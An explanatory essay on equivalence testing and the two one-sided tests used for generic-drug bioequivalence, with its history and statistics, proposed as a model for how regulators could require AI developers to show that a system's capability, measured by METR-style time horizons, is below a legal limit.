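# Equivalence and non-inferiority testing as a template for proving an AI system is below a threshold

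## Why is failing to find a capability not proof that it is absent?

Equivalence testing and non-inferiority testing are statistical methods for showing that any difference is too small to matter. An ordinary significance test is used to detect a difference, while these methods are used to rule out a difference larger than a size fixed in advance. Drug regulators rely on them when a company wants to sell a generic drug. They presume that the generic differs from the original, and the company has to show that any difference is within set limits.

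If a law capped an AI system's capabilities, a developer could test its system, find no sign that it exceeds the cap, and report that result. Whether the report should satisfy a regulator depends on how likely the tests were to detect an excess if there was one. Medical statisticians worked through this question decades ago.

### A trial too small to find a difference

*Octreotide infusion or emergency sclerotherapy for variceal haemorrhage* (Sung, Yung and colleagues, 1993) reports a trial of two treatments in 100 patients with bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet. Doctors either injected the vein with a chemical to close it (sclerotherapy) or gave an infusion of the drug octreotide. Sclerotherapy initially controlled the bleeding in 90% of those who received it, and octreotide in 84%. The difference was not statistically significant, and Sung and colleagues concluded that the treatments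 were "equally effective".

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that researchers presume true until the data count strongly enough against it. Here the null hypothesis was that the two treatments work equally well. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Sung and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.55, so two equally effective treatments would produce a gap at least this wide in more than half of such trials. That is far above 0.05, the level below which researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis. But a large p-value is only an absence of evidence against the null hypothesis, not support for it, as Krishnamachari explains in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a tutorial for engineers.

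Researchers running a test of this kind can reject a true null hypothesis (a type I error) or fail to reject a false one (a type II error). The 0.05 convention caps the risk of a type I error at 5% but doesn't cap the risk of a type II error, which depends mostly on the size of the real difference and how much data the researchers collect. Power is the probability of avoiding a type II error when the real difference is a given size.

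*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), the one-page note that made the octreotide trial a well-known example, points out that the trial's own reported calculation called for 1,800 patients. With 100, the trial had only 5% power to detect the difference between treatments that its investigators considered clinically worthwhile. About 95% of such trials would therefore find no significant difference even if the treatments differed by that amount. Because the type I error rate was also 5%, about the same share would find none if the treatments were identical. A doctor who heard only that the result was "not significant" would have learned almost nothing about which was true.

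"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence," the title of Altman and Bland's note, is a little too strong as a universal rule. If the trial had had 90% power, it would have missed a real difference of the relevant size only one time in ten, so a non-significant result would have been decent evidence that no such difference existed. A failed search is some evidence of absence when the search was good, but readers can't tell how good it was from the words "no significant difference."

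A confidence interval does give that information. It is a range calculated from the data by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. Sung and colleagues printed theirs as 0 to 19.5 percentage points in favour of sclerotherapy. The lower figure cannot be right, because an interval that starts at zero corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, not the study's 0.55. If the patients were split evenly into two groups of 50, the standard formula gives a range from about 7 points in favour of octreotide to about 19 points in favour of sclerotherapy. That range includes equal effectiveness, but it also includes a difference large enough that nearly one in five patients given octreotide would keep bleeding when sclerotherapy could have prevented it.

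Small trials of this sort were common. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials with non-significant results from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Only 30% of them had enough patients for 90% power to detect even a 50% difference in effectiveness. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, of which only five found a statistically significant effect. When researchers pooled the trials, they found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors had been slow to recognize the treatment's value because most of the individual trials looked like failures.

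The habit has persisted. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, a survey of ten journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021, estimates that about 81% of the articles that discussed a non-significant effect may have interpreted it as no effect. The estimate fell only slightly, from 82% for 2009 to 78% for 2021.

The same arithmetic applies to AI with little change. Suppose an evaluator draws ten tasks at random from some dangerous category and a model fails all of them. A model that can do 20% of the tasks in that category would fail ten in a row about 11% of the time, so ten failures do not rule it out. At the usual 5% error rate, the highest success rate consistent with ten failures is about 26%. After a hundred failures on a hundred separate tasks, it drops to about 3%, but it never reaches zero, however many tasks the evaluator adds. No finite test can therefore prove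 that a system lacks the capability entirely, so a legal limit must be set above zero, such as a success rate below 5%, if anyone is to prove compliance with it.

### What a time horizon measures

Success rates on one category of task make an awkward legal limit because they depend heavily on which tasks the evaluator chose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more general measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which an AI system is expected to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%.

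Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They gathered 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An easy one, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. A hard one, rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs many times faster, takes eight hours. For most tasks they timed skilled professionals and averaged the successful attempts (with a geometric mean, which damps the effect of a few very slow people). For the rest they relied on researchers' estimates. They then had each AI system try each task about eight times and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

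probability of success = σ( β × (log *h* − log *t*) )

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitted parameters are *β*, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside the brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

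The time horizon measures task difficulty by how long the task takes a person. People often misread it as the length of time that an AI system can work on its own, a reading METR rejects in the questions and answers on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a system with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in an hour or two. Switching every system off after an hour would therefore not enforce a limit on the time horizon. METR also treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task.

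The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and individual tasks can be far from it. On tasks about as long as its horizon, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends on which success rate is chosen. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, so a statute that specified "eight hours" without a success rate would be ambiguous by about that factor.

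The task suite keeps changing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

### Two presumptions, three outcomes

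Suppose a law sets the limit at a 50% time horizon of eight hours, an arbitrary figure. A regulator enforcing it can use the same evaluation data to address either of two questions.

Under a presumed-below rule, the null hypothesis is that the system's horizon is below eight hours, and the regulator looks for proof that it is higher. The system stays lawful unless the whole confidence interval lies above the limit. Under a presumed-above rule, the null hypothesis is that the horizon is eight hours or more, and the developer must prove that it is lower. The system becomes lawful only if the upper end of the interval, called the upper confidence bound, is below the limit. The true value exceeds this bound in only a small stated share of repeated studies.

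It is tempting to think that these come to the same thing, since a system is either below eight hours or it isn't. The system is, but the data may not settle which. Here are three imaginary evaluations against the eight-hour limit:

| Confidence interval for the horizon | Proof that it is above? | Proof that it is below? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 hours | Yes | No | Shown above |
| 2 to 6 hours | No | Yes | Shown below |
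| 3 to 20 hours | No | No | Undetermined |

The evaluation with an interval of 3 to 20 hours fails both tests. A developer could truthfully announce that it found no significant evidence of a breach, even though it also found no significant evidence of compliance. Intervals this wide do occur. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The choice of presumption matters only when an evaluation cannot show whether a system is above or below the threshold. Given the same data, the developer may release such a system if the rule presumes it is below the threshold, but not if the rule presumes it is above. If evaluations were very precise, few systems would be undetermined and the presumption would rarely matter. When evaluations are imprecise, it decides most of the cases people would dispute.

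The regulator's presumption serves as the null hypothesis, so it also determines which error the test caps. The test limits the risk of wrongly rejecting the null, while the opposite risk depends on the quality of the study. Under a presumed-below rule, the test caps the risk of condemning a system that is in fact under the limit. Under a presumed-above rule, it caps the risk of certifying a system that is in fact at or over the limit, and that cap is the false-pass rate. Power under a presumed-above rule is the probability that a system truly below the limit passes.

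Suppose the 95% interval runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, which is about the precision METR describes as historically typical, and errors are symmetric on that doubling scale. Suppose also that a system's true horizon is 16 hours, twice the legal limit of eight. To prove a breach, the regulator needs the lower end of the interval to be above eight hours, so the estimate must be above 16. That happens in half of evaluations. In the other half, the system stays on the market with a report that no breach was found. Under a presumed-above rule, the same system would pass only if its estimate were below four hours, which would happen in fewer than one evaluation in 10,000.

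This protection would burden developers of weaker systems. A system with a true horizon of four hours, half the limit, would also need an estimate below four hours to pass, so it would fail half the time despite being lawful. Its developer could improve the odds by paying for a larger and more precise evaluation. A rule that presumes systems are below the limit creates the opposite incentive, because collecting less data widens the interval and makes a breach harder to prove. Presumably few developers would deliberately run a bad evaluation, but this rule would give them no legal reason to spend money on improving theirs.

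The choice between the presumptions is not a statistical one, because it depends on which error does more damage. Altman and Bland thought it usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence in its favour. But in public health, they were wary of officials treating a lack of evidence of harm as a reason to do nothing. Their examples included pesticide residues in drinking water and the possible spread of bovine spongiform encephalopathy from cows. A regulator of AI systems could take a middle course, such as ordering further tests of an undetermined system or allowing a restricted release while the tests run. It would still have to decide whether the developer may sell the system in the meantime.

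## How do the two one-sided tests show that two drugs are equivalent?

A company that wants approval for a generic drug must meet a presumed-above rule that also has a lower limit. The generic might put too much of the active ingredient into patients' blood, which risks side effects, or too little, which risks leaving the disease untreated. The company has to rule out both, and the standard procedure is the two one-sided tests, or TOST.

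Two products that contain the same molecule can still differ in effect, because the rest of the formulation affects how much of the molecule reaches the bloodstream and how fast. *Statistical issues in bioequivalance* (Senn, 2001) describes a trial of two dry-powder versions of the asthma drug formoterol, both developed by the same company. One turned out to be four times as potent as the other, which surprised the trial's designers.

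### What the volunteers do

Regulators accept a study of drug levels in the blood, which costs the company far less than repeating the original drug's full programme of clinical trials. Brown, Hwang and Munk (1997), in *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem*, write that developing an equivalent drug typically costs 1% or less of what it costs to develop a new one.

Such a study usually enrols 12 to 30 healthy volunteers in a crossover design. Half take the generic first and the original once the first dose has cleared, and the other half take them in the opposite order. After each dose, researchers draw blood repeatedly and plot the drug's concentration over time. The area under that curve (AUC) measures the body's total exposure to the drug, and the highest point (Cmax) is the peak concentration.

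People differ widely in how they absorb and clear a drug. In a crossover study those differences mostly cancel, because researchers compare each volunteer's results on the two drugs. The remaining variation is within-subject variation, the amount by which one person's AUC would vary between doses of the same product. It largely determines how many volunteers the company needs.

Researchers analyse the logarithm of each AUC, which turns a ratio between products into a difference. It also makes the data less skewed, since a few people usually have much higher values than the rest. Converting the average difference back gives a ratio of geometric means. The usual limits for that ratio are 80% and 125%, which replaced an earlier convention of plus or minus 20%. Because 0.80 is 1 divided by 1.25, the limits are the same distance from zero on the natural-log scale, at −0.223 and +0.223.

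The two one-sided tests concern the average ratio, and two products could match on average but still differ in particular patients. Regulators and statisticians argued for years over whether companies should have to rule that out too, and Senn thought they should not.

### Two hypotheses and two tests

Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, gave the method its standard form. Schuirmann worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the case for the procedure came from inside the regulator. Write μT for the true average of the test product (the generic), μR for that of the reference product (the original), and θ₁ and θ₂ for the lower and upper limits. The hypotheses are:

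H₀: μT − μR ≤ θ₁ or μT − μR ≥ θ₂

H₁: θ₁ < μT − μR < θ₂

The company has to reject the null hypothesis, H₀, that the products differ by at least as much as one of the limits. These limits, called margins, are the largest differences that count as acceptable. Experts in medicine and pharmaceutics set them before anyone sees the data, and Schuirmann said that setting them is not the statistician's job.

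The null hypothesis has two parts, "too low" and "too high", and researchers test each with an ordinary one-sided t-test. If D is the observed difference and SE is its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in D), the two test statistics are:

t₁ = (D − θ₁) / SE

t₂ = (θ₂ − D) / SE

Each test statistic is the distance from the observed difference (D) to one of the limits, measured in standard errors (SE). In a balanced crossover study, SE equals s√(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of volunteers and *s* is the estimated within-subject standard deviation. Having more volunteers or less variation lowers SE, which raises both statistics if D lies between the limits.

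The generic passes only if both statistics reach a critical value, which researchers look up in a table of Student's t distribution. The value depends on the chosen error rate and on the degrees of freedom, a measure of how much information the study provides for estimating *s*. A standard study with 24 volunteers has 22 degrees of freedom, and at the usual 5% error rate the critical value is 1.717. If t₁ is 5 and t₂ is 1.5, the generic fails because the data rule out "too low" but not "too high". Failing doesn't prove that the products differ, and the company may run another study.

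A little algebra turns the rule into a picture. Requiring both statistics to be at least 1.717 is the same as requiring:

D − 1.717 × SE ≥ θ₁ and D + 1.717 × SE ≤ θ₂

The two left-hand sides are the ends of the ordinary 90% confidence interval for the difference, so a company can check whether that interval fits between the limits instead of computing the t statistics. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (Li, Sinks and colleagues, 2023) gives the FDA's rule in this form, requiring the 90% interval for the ratio of geometric means to fall within 80–125%.

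The 90% figure confuses people because a test with a 5% error rate normally goes with a 95% interval. But a 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, and a generic that is too strong can pass by mistake only through an error at the upper end. The error rate is therefore 5%, provided the interval leaves out the same amount at both ends. Li and colleagues point out that a statistician could build a valid 90% interval that leaves out the whole 10% at the top and nothing at the bottom. A rule based on that interval would pass a product exactly at the upper limit 10% of the time. So a law with a single upper limit should specify the error rate at that end, since "a 90% confidence interval" could mean a false-pass rate of either 5% or 10%.

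Whether 5% per side is strict enough is debatable. Before Schuirmann's paper, the statistician Kirkwood proposed a 95% interval, which allows only 2.5% per side. The FDA effectively applies 2.5% when a company tests a new drug against a placebo. In Berger and Senn (2014), *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, two statisticians who disagree about much else agree that the FDA's error rates are somewhat inconsistent.

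### Why two tests need no correction

TOST runs each of its two tests at the full 5%, although researchers who run several tests usually make each one stricter. They do this because running more tests usually raises the risk of a false result. If a researcher runs two independent tests at 5% and announces a discovery when either succeeds, the risk of a false discovery is nearly 10%.

The difference is that both tests have to succeed. Suppose the generic is too strong, with a true ratio of 130%. Rejecting "too low" would then be correct. The generic can pass wrongly only if the company also rejects "too high", and the chance of that is at most 5%. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that this is because at most one of the two null hypotheses can be true, and illustrates the point with a food-safety comparison of two potato varieties.

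Statisticians call TOST an intersection-union test because its null hypothesis is a union ("too low or too high") and a pass requires an intersection (both rejected). The chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of either one, so the error rate stays controlled even when both null hypotheses can be true at once. In the discussion below Berger and Senn's exchange on her blog, the philosopher Deborah Mayo imagines an applicant for a job that requires ability in both philosophy and statistics. The applicant might be weak in both, but the chance of wrongly passing both tests is still no higher than the chance of wrongly passing one.

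A regulator can therefore require a generic to pass on AUC and on Cmax, at 5% each, without raising the false-pass rate above 5%. But requiring a product to pass every test reduces power. If a good product had a 90% chance of passing on each of five independent measures, it would pass on all five only 59% of the time. Real measures are usually correlated, which reduces the loss, but *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (2024) still reports that power falls rapidly as the number of outcomes grows, especially when some of them are very variable.

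### The method TOST replaced

Regulators and companies had commonly used a method that Schuirmann called the power approach, which required more than a finding of "no significant difference". Researchers first tested the null hypothesis of zero difference at the 5% level. If they found no significant difference, they estimated the test's power to detect a difference as large as the limit, and declared the products equivalent if that power was at least 80%.

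The second step was a real safeguard. It would have disqualified the small octreotide trial. But the combination behaves strangely, as Schuirmann showed with an example in which the limits are ±20 units and the study has 10 degrees of freedom. Suppose two studies both observe a difference of 10 units, the first with a standard error of 6 and the second, a much more precise study, with a standard error of 2. Applying both methods to the two studies gives opposite verdicts:

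| Standard error | Largest difference the power approach accepts | Power approach | 90% interval | TOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13.4 | Pass | −0.9 to 20.9 | Fail |
| 2 | 4.5 | Fail | 6.4 to 13.6 | Pass |

The precise study is good evidence that the true difference is around 10 units, well inside the limit of 20, but it fails the power approach because its data are precise enough to show that the difference isn't zero. The imprecise study passes, even though it can't rule out a difference above 20. Once the standard error is low enough to meet the 80% requirement (6.44 in this example), any further gain in precision makes the power approach harder to satisfy. A company whose product really differed by 10 units would have the best chance of passing with a study that only just met the requirement.

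The power approach also let through more bad products than its users thought. Many of them believed that its false-pass rate was 5%, because they ran the first test at the 5% level. Others believed it was 20%, the complement of the 80% power. Schuirmann calculated the real rate for products whose true difference sits exactly at the limit, and it matched neither belief. It depended on the precision of the study, and its peak rose with the degrees of freedom:

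| Degrees of freedom | Highest false-pass rate under the power approach |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0% |
| 20 | 7.8% |
| 40 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 11.9% |

As the degrees of freedom increase further, the peak approaches 20%. In a very large study, the estimated power is close to the true power, so a study with barely 80% power meets the requirement and then misses a difference at the limit one time in five. In a small study, the estimate varies more, and many studies with that precision fail the power requirement by chance.

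For very precise studies, on the other hand, the power approach's false-pass rate falls to practically zero, but products whose true difference is within the limit can fail too. Schuirmann considered a study with 40 degrees of freedom whose standard error is one-eighth of the limit. Under the power approach, two identical products pass 95% of the time, but a product whose true difference is 60% of the limit almost never passes. Under TOST, the same product would pass about 93% of the time.

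At the other extreme, when the standard error was half the limit, TOST gave identical products slightly less than a 25% chance of passing, which Schuirmann found disappointing, but the power approach gave them almost no chance. Some acceptable products were more likely to pass under the power approach in one range of precision, but in that range its false-pass rate reached 9.6%. Schuirmann showed that a regulator willing to tolerate that rate could run each of the two one-sided tests at 9.5% and give every acceptable product at least as good a chance of passing as the power approach did.

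### An example with 24 volunteers

Suppose 24 volunteers complete a crossover study and the generic's average AUC is 105% of the original's. On the log scale, the observed difference D is 0.049, and the limits are −0.223 and +0.223. Whether the generic passes depends on how variable the drug is.

If within-subject variation is 20%, the standard deviation on the log scale is 0.198. Multiplying by √(2/24) gives a standard error of 0.057. The 90% interval is then 0.049 ± 1.717 × 0.057, or 95% to 116% when converted back to ratios. If within-subject variation is 45%, the standard error more than doubles, and the same steps give an interval from 85% to 130%.

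| | 20% variation | 45% variation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error (log scale) | 0.057 | 0.124 |
| t₁, against "too low" (needs 1.717) | 4.76 | 2.19 |
| t₂, against "too high" (needs 1.717) | 3.05 | 1.41 |
| 90% interval for the ratio | 95% to 116% | 85% to 130% |
| p-value in an ordinary test for a difference | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Result | Equivalent | Not shown |

An ordinary test for a difference finds no significant difference in either study. Its p-value is higher in the noisy one, so a reader who treated a high p-value as evidence of similarity would be more confident about the drug with the weaker evidence. The second generic may be as good as the first. The data show that patients don't absorb too little of it, but they don't rule out that patients would absorb 30% more of it than of the original. The result is undetermined, so the product stays off the market.

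The company can run a larger study. With the same ratio and variation, a study of 36 volunteers would have passed. The company could also have predicted that its study would probably fail. At 45% variation, a study of 24 volunteers has only about a one-in-eight chance of passing even if the two products are identical, compared with about 97% at 20% variation.

### The objection from noisy data

If a drug is variable enough, the 90% interval is wider than the gap between the limits, and no result can pass, not even an observed ratio of exactly 100%. With 24 volunteers, this happens once the estimated within-subject variation exceeds about 47%. Brown and colleagues' main objection was that the power of TOST falls to zero as the data get noisier, even for identical products. Statisticians call such a test biased because some equivalent products have a lower chance of passing than the 5% allowed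 for products at the limit.

TOST also becomes stricter than its nominal 5% false-pass rate as the standard error grows. *Efficient model-based Bioequivalence Testing* (2020) gives a formula for the actual rate for a drug exactly at the equivalence limit, when the standard error is known. The rate is 5% minus a term that grows with the standard error, and it reaches zero when the standard error is so large that no result can pass. In the example, the rate is almost exactly 5% for the study with 20% variation and about 2.5% for the study with 45% variation, so the second study uses only half of the risk that the regulator was willing to accept. Several statisticians have tried to use the rest by designing tests that pass more products while keeping the false-pass rate at or near 5%.

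Hauck and Anderson proposed an early alternative to TOST in the 1980s. Under TOST, the p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two one-sided p-values, so both must be small for a product to pass. Hauck and Anderson's method in effect uses the difference between them. Schuirmann objected with a hypothetical study in which the p-value is 0.44 against "too low" and 0.40 against "too high". Neither is close to significant, but the difference is 0.04, so the product passes at the 0.05 level. With limits of ±20 units, those p-values would correspond to a standard error of nearly 100, so the study would provide almost no evidence about whether the products are equivalent.

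Brown and colleagues constructed a test whose false-pass rate at the limit is exactly 5% however noisy the data are. It passes every study that TOST passes and some others. But like Hauck and Anderson's method, it has the odd feature that if the data are noisy enough, the product will pass whatever difference the study observes, even one outside the limits. When one of the three presented the work at a statistics meeting in 1993, members of the audience raised this point. Brown and colleagues replied that they had looked for a fundamental argument against such a test and hadn't found one. They also cited a proof that any test which refuses to pass studies beyond some level of noise must lose all its power as noise increases. So no cleverer design could remove TOST's loss of power while still failing every study that is too noisy.

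Two trimmed versions of the test address objections to the odd cases. One never declares equivalence when the observed difference is outside the limits, and the other never does so when the study's noise is above a certain level. Both are still more powerful than TOST.

Brown and colleagues found that their test's improvement over TOST is negligible when the standard error is below 40% of the limit or when the study has more than 80% power. They noted that well-designed studies often fall in that range. When the standard error was about 55% of the limit, their test had almost twice the power of TOST for identical products. In the example, the standard error is 26% of the limit in one study and 56% in the other, so only the second would benefit much. That study has about a one-in-eight chance of success with TOST, and would probably fail even if that chance doubled.

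*Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* uses a less radical method, the α-TOST, which keeps the two one-sided tests but raises the error rate allowed in each until the actual false-pass rate reaches 5%. If the standard error in the noisy example were known exactly, each test could run at about 6.8%. An observed ratio of up to about 104% would then pass, compared with about 102% under standard TOST, but the observed 105% would still fail. I think this is the most defensible repair because it keeps the false-pass risk at the level the regulator chose, though few studies that were far from passing would pass under it.

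Romano (2005), in *Optimal testing of equivalence hypotheses*, showed that with fixed limits and a growing sample, the power of TOST approaches the best that any valid test can achieve, which weakens the case for alternatives to TOST in larger studies. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) keeps the structure of TOST but replaces p-values with e-values, for which larger numbers mean stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. It uses the smaller of the two e-values, so the result still depends on the weaker evidence.

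Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, rejected the whole framework. He argued that approving a generic is a decision, so regulators should weight the loss from each mistake by its probability and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. In the version that Senn examined, approving an extremely different product is 19 times as bad as rejecting a perfect one. But the loss rises so slowly as products diverge that a study could pass with a standard error of up to 2.29 on the log scale, an uncertainty of about a factor of ten. Under TOST the maximum is 0.136. Approving a product that delivered three times the intended dose would count as only 13 times worse than rejecting a perfect generic. Lindley conceded that the loss function might not be steep enough. Senn thought this almost certain, though he still considered drug equivalence a promising place to apply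 decision analysis.

Regulators kept TOST. In 2023, 36 years after Schuirmann's paper, Li and colleagues still described the 90% interval as the FDA's standard approach. This may be partly because TOST is easy to explain and check, while some of its rivals need numerical methods to find the boundary between a pass and a fail. In the 2014 exchange, Senn saw no sign that the FDA was in a hurry to replace it, and suggested that the agency would feel entitled to ask for two separate demonstrations. A company with a new drug has to show that it works and that patients can tolerate it. A company with a generic shows that it works by ruling out "too low" and that patients can tolerate it by ruling out "too high", and strong evidence for one doesn't make up for weak evidence for the other.

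Schuirmann himself defended the two one-sided tests more bluntly. He wrote that "There is such a thing as an inadequate study," and that such a study should have no chance of establishing equivalence. But he conceded that Hauck and Anderson's method had real advantages at moderate levels of noise, and that a compromise might turn out best.

I think the strongest argument for TOST over the more lenient tests is one Senn made in 2001. Those tests assume that a regulator must accept or reject a product once and for all, but in practice the regulator can also ask for more data. An approval exposes patients to the product straight away, while a company that fails can usually try again with a larger study. More data are most useful when the existing data are noisy, which is when the lenient tests and TOST disagree.

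## Where does the 80–125% interval come from, and how well has it worked?

Until the 1970s, regulators judged whether two drug products were equivalent mainly by their chemistry. They generally treated two tablets as the same medicine if both contained the same amount of the same ingredient and met standards for purity and disintegration. *Bioequivalence* (Carpenter and Tobbell, 2011) traces how that assumption failed and how the FDA came to require evidence from patients' blood.

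### Same dose, different effect

The most important failure involved digoxin, a heart drug whose toxic dose is not far above its effective one. In October 1971, Finnish researchers reported that two commercial versions were absorbed at significantly different rates. That same year, Lindenbaum and colleagues gave four volunteers equal doses from different manufacturers, and peak blood levels were seven times as high with one product as with another.

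Careless manufacturing caused some of the trouble. Jerome Skelly, a former FDA official quoted in BEBAC's *A Short History of Bioequivalence*, recalled a company that mixed its digoxin by putting the ingredients in a 55-gallon drum and rolling it across the floor a few times. The drug content of its tablets ranged from 10% to 156%. Parts of the FDA concluded that uneven tablets were the whole problem and that better quality control could fix it.

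The epilepsy drug phenytoin was a harder case because checking the dose in each capsule would not have revealed the problem. When the inactive filler in one formulation changed from calcium sulphate to lactose, patients on an unchanged dose absorbed more of the drug, and some developed symptoms of poisoning.

These cases started an argument about the burden of proof. An editorial in the *Lancet* advised doctors to assume that versions of drugs like digoxin were not equivalent until someone had shown how patients absorbed them. At a conference in Montreal, Ontario's deputy health minister, Allen Dyer, argued the opposite, that chemically matching products were interchangeable unless there was evidence to the contrary. Gerhard Levy, a pharmacy professor, asked Dyer whether all drugs should also count as safe and effective unless data showed otherwise. Regulators eventually adopted Levy's presumption,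 but they still had to decide how similar two products must be to count as equivalent.

### The rules that came before

Canada's regulator began by accepting generics with 80% to 120% of the original's bioavailability, the extent to which the drug reaches the bloodstream. It had abandoned this range by November 1973, after studies found that 80% was dangerously low for some drugs and 120% caused serious poisoning with others. It decided that it should set a separate range for each drug, based on how toxic the drug is and how its effect changes with the dose.

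The FDA kept a general figure, and its early rule required a generic's mean AUC (total exposure) to be within 20% of the original's. The rule applied to the observed means and did not account for chance error, so a small, noisy study could pass by luck. The FDA later added the power approach, which had the faults that Schuirmann exposed.

Another attempt, the 75/75 rule, applied to individuals. For at least 75% of the volunteers, the generic's bioavailability had to be between 75% and 125% of the original's in the same person. The result depended heavily on how variable the drug was, even though a rule about individuals sounds more protective of patients than one about averages. Within-subject variation alone can put people outside the range. If that variation is 20%, only about 64% of volunteers would land inside when the two products are identical, so with 24 volunteers an identical product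 would fail about five times in six. At 10% variation, it would almost always pass.

Carpenter and Tobbell date the 75/75 rule to 1982–1992, but an FDA task force reported in 1988 that the agency no longer based decisions on it. The FDA returned to the idea of protecting individuals in *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001), which offered companies a more sophisticated test of "individual bioequivalence". In a 2022 draft replacement with the same title, the FDA notes that regulators do not currently use that test.

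### Why 20%, and why 125%

The 20% figure is a medical judgement, and no experiment identified it as the point where harm begins. Davit, Nwakama and colleagues (2009), in *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs*, attribute it to FDA medical experts who decided that, for most drugs, a 20% difference in blood concentration would not matter clinically.

The task force had to defend that judgement after critics at a 1986 public hearing called it too lax. Citeline's *FDA Standard of 20 Adequate to Assure Bioequivalence of Generics*, a trade-press account of the task force's report, gives its reasons. One was that clinical studies have difficulty detecting the effect of even a 50–100% difference in dose. This is weak support, because studies that insensitive, like the octreotide trial, cannot show that a smaller difference is harmless. The task force's better argument was that ordinary medical practice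 already produces larger differences. Doctors rarely adjust doses for body weight or other factors that affect blood levels, so blood levels can differ by much more than 20% between patients taking the same product.

In July 1992 the FDA issued guidance that combined the elements of the modern rule. It recommended the two one-sided tests, a 90% confidence interval and an analysis of log-transformed data, with limits that were usually 80–125%.

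The case for logarithms starts with how AUC arises:

AUC = (F × D) / (V × k)

Here F is the fraction of the dose that the body absorbs, D is the dose, V is the volume through which the drug spreads and k is the rate at which the body removes it. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum, which fits the standard statistical model's assumption that effects add. When one volunteer takes the same dose of both products, and V and k stay the same, everything except F cancels from the ratio of AUCs, so the ratio compares how much of each product the volunteer absorbed.

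The upper limit comes from applying the 20% judgement in both directions. One test has to show that the generic delivers at least 80% as much as the original, and the other that the original delivers at least 80% as much as the generic. The second requirement limits the ratio of generic to original to 1/0.8, or 125%. The verdict is then the same whichever product researchers treat as the reference. Under limits of 80–120%, a product at 80% would just meet the lower limit, but reversing the roles would give a ratio of 125%, which exceeds the upper limit.

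The FDA could also have made the limits symmetrical by keeping 120% and raising the lower limit to 83%, but it chose the looser pair, 80–125%. The extra five points in the upper limit therefore come from arithmetic, not from a separate finding that patients can safely absorb 25% too much.

### What a passing generic can look like

The whole confidence interval must fit within the 80–125% limits, so the estimated ratio of generic to original must be well inside them. With 24 volunteers and 20% within-subject variation, the observed ratio must be between about 88% and 113%. Davit and colleagues cite a similar estimate, that products whose means differ by more than 12–13% are unlikely to pass. They call it a common error to think the limits allow a generic to deliver anything from 20% less to 25% more of the drug than the original.

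But that estimate depends on the size of the study. Most companies enrol 24 to 36 volunteers, and in a larger study a generic can pass with an estimate closer to a limit. At 20% variation, a generic whose true AUC is 15% above the original's would pass about 40% of the time with 24 volunteers and about 90% of the time with 100. The rule doesn't forbid such a product, but its maker would need a larger, more expensive study to have a good chance of approval.

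### The record since 1992

Davit and colleagues, most of them at the FDA, collected 2,070 studies supporting generics that the agency approved from 1996 to 2007. Their abstract gives an average difference between generic and original of 3.56% for AUC and 4.35% for Cmax, the peak concentration, but the main text gives 3.23% and 4.57%. The main text is probably right, because the abstract's 4.35% is lower than the average for each of the two groups in the total (4.43% for immediate-release products and 5.44% for modified-release products).

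By either set of figures, the typical generic was very close to the original. AUC differed by less than 10% in 97.6% of studies, and Cmax differed by less than 10% in 91.5%. The ratios ranged from 86% to 116% for AUC and from 83% to 118% for Cmax.

Much of the average difference may be due to chance. In a study with 24 volunteers and 20% variation, two identical products would appear to differ by about 4.6% on average. An average difference of 3% or 4% is therefore roughly what might be observed in such studies if generics matched the originals exactly.

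Davit and colleagues counted only studies that passed, which is the main weakness of this evidence. Until July 2009, companies didn't have to submit failed studies, so a company could in principle have run several on the same product and sent the FDA only the successful one. A product exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one study, but about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. The FDA now requires companies to submit the results of every bioequivalence study on the formulation they want to sell.

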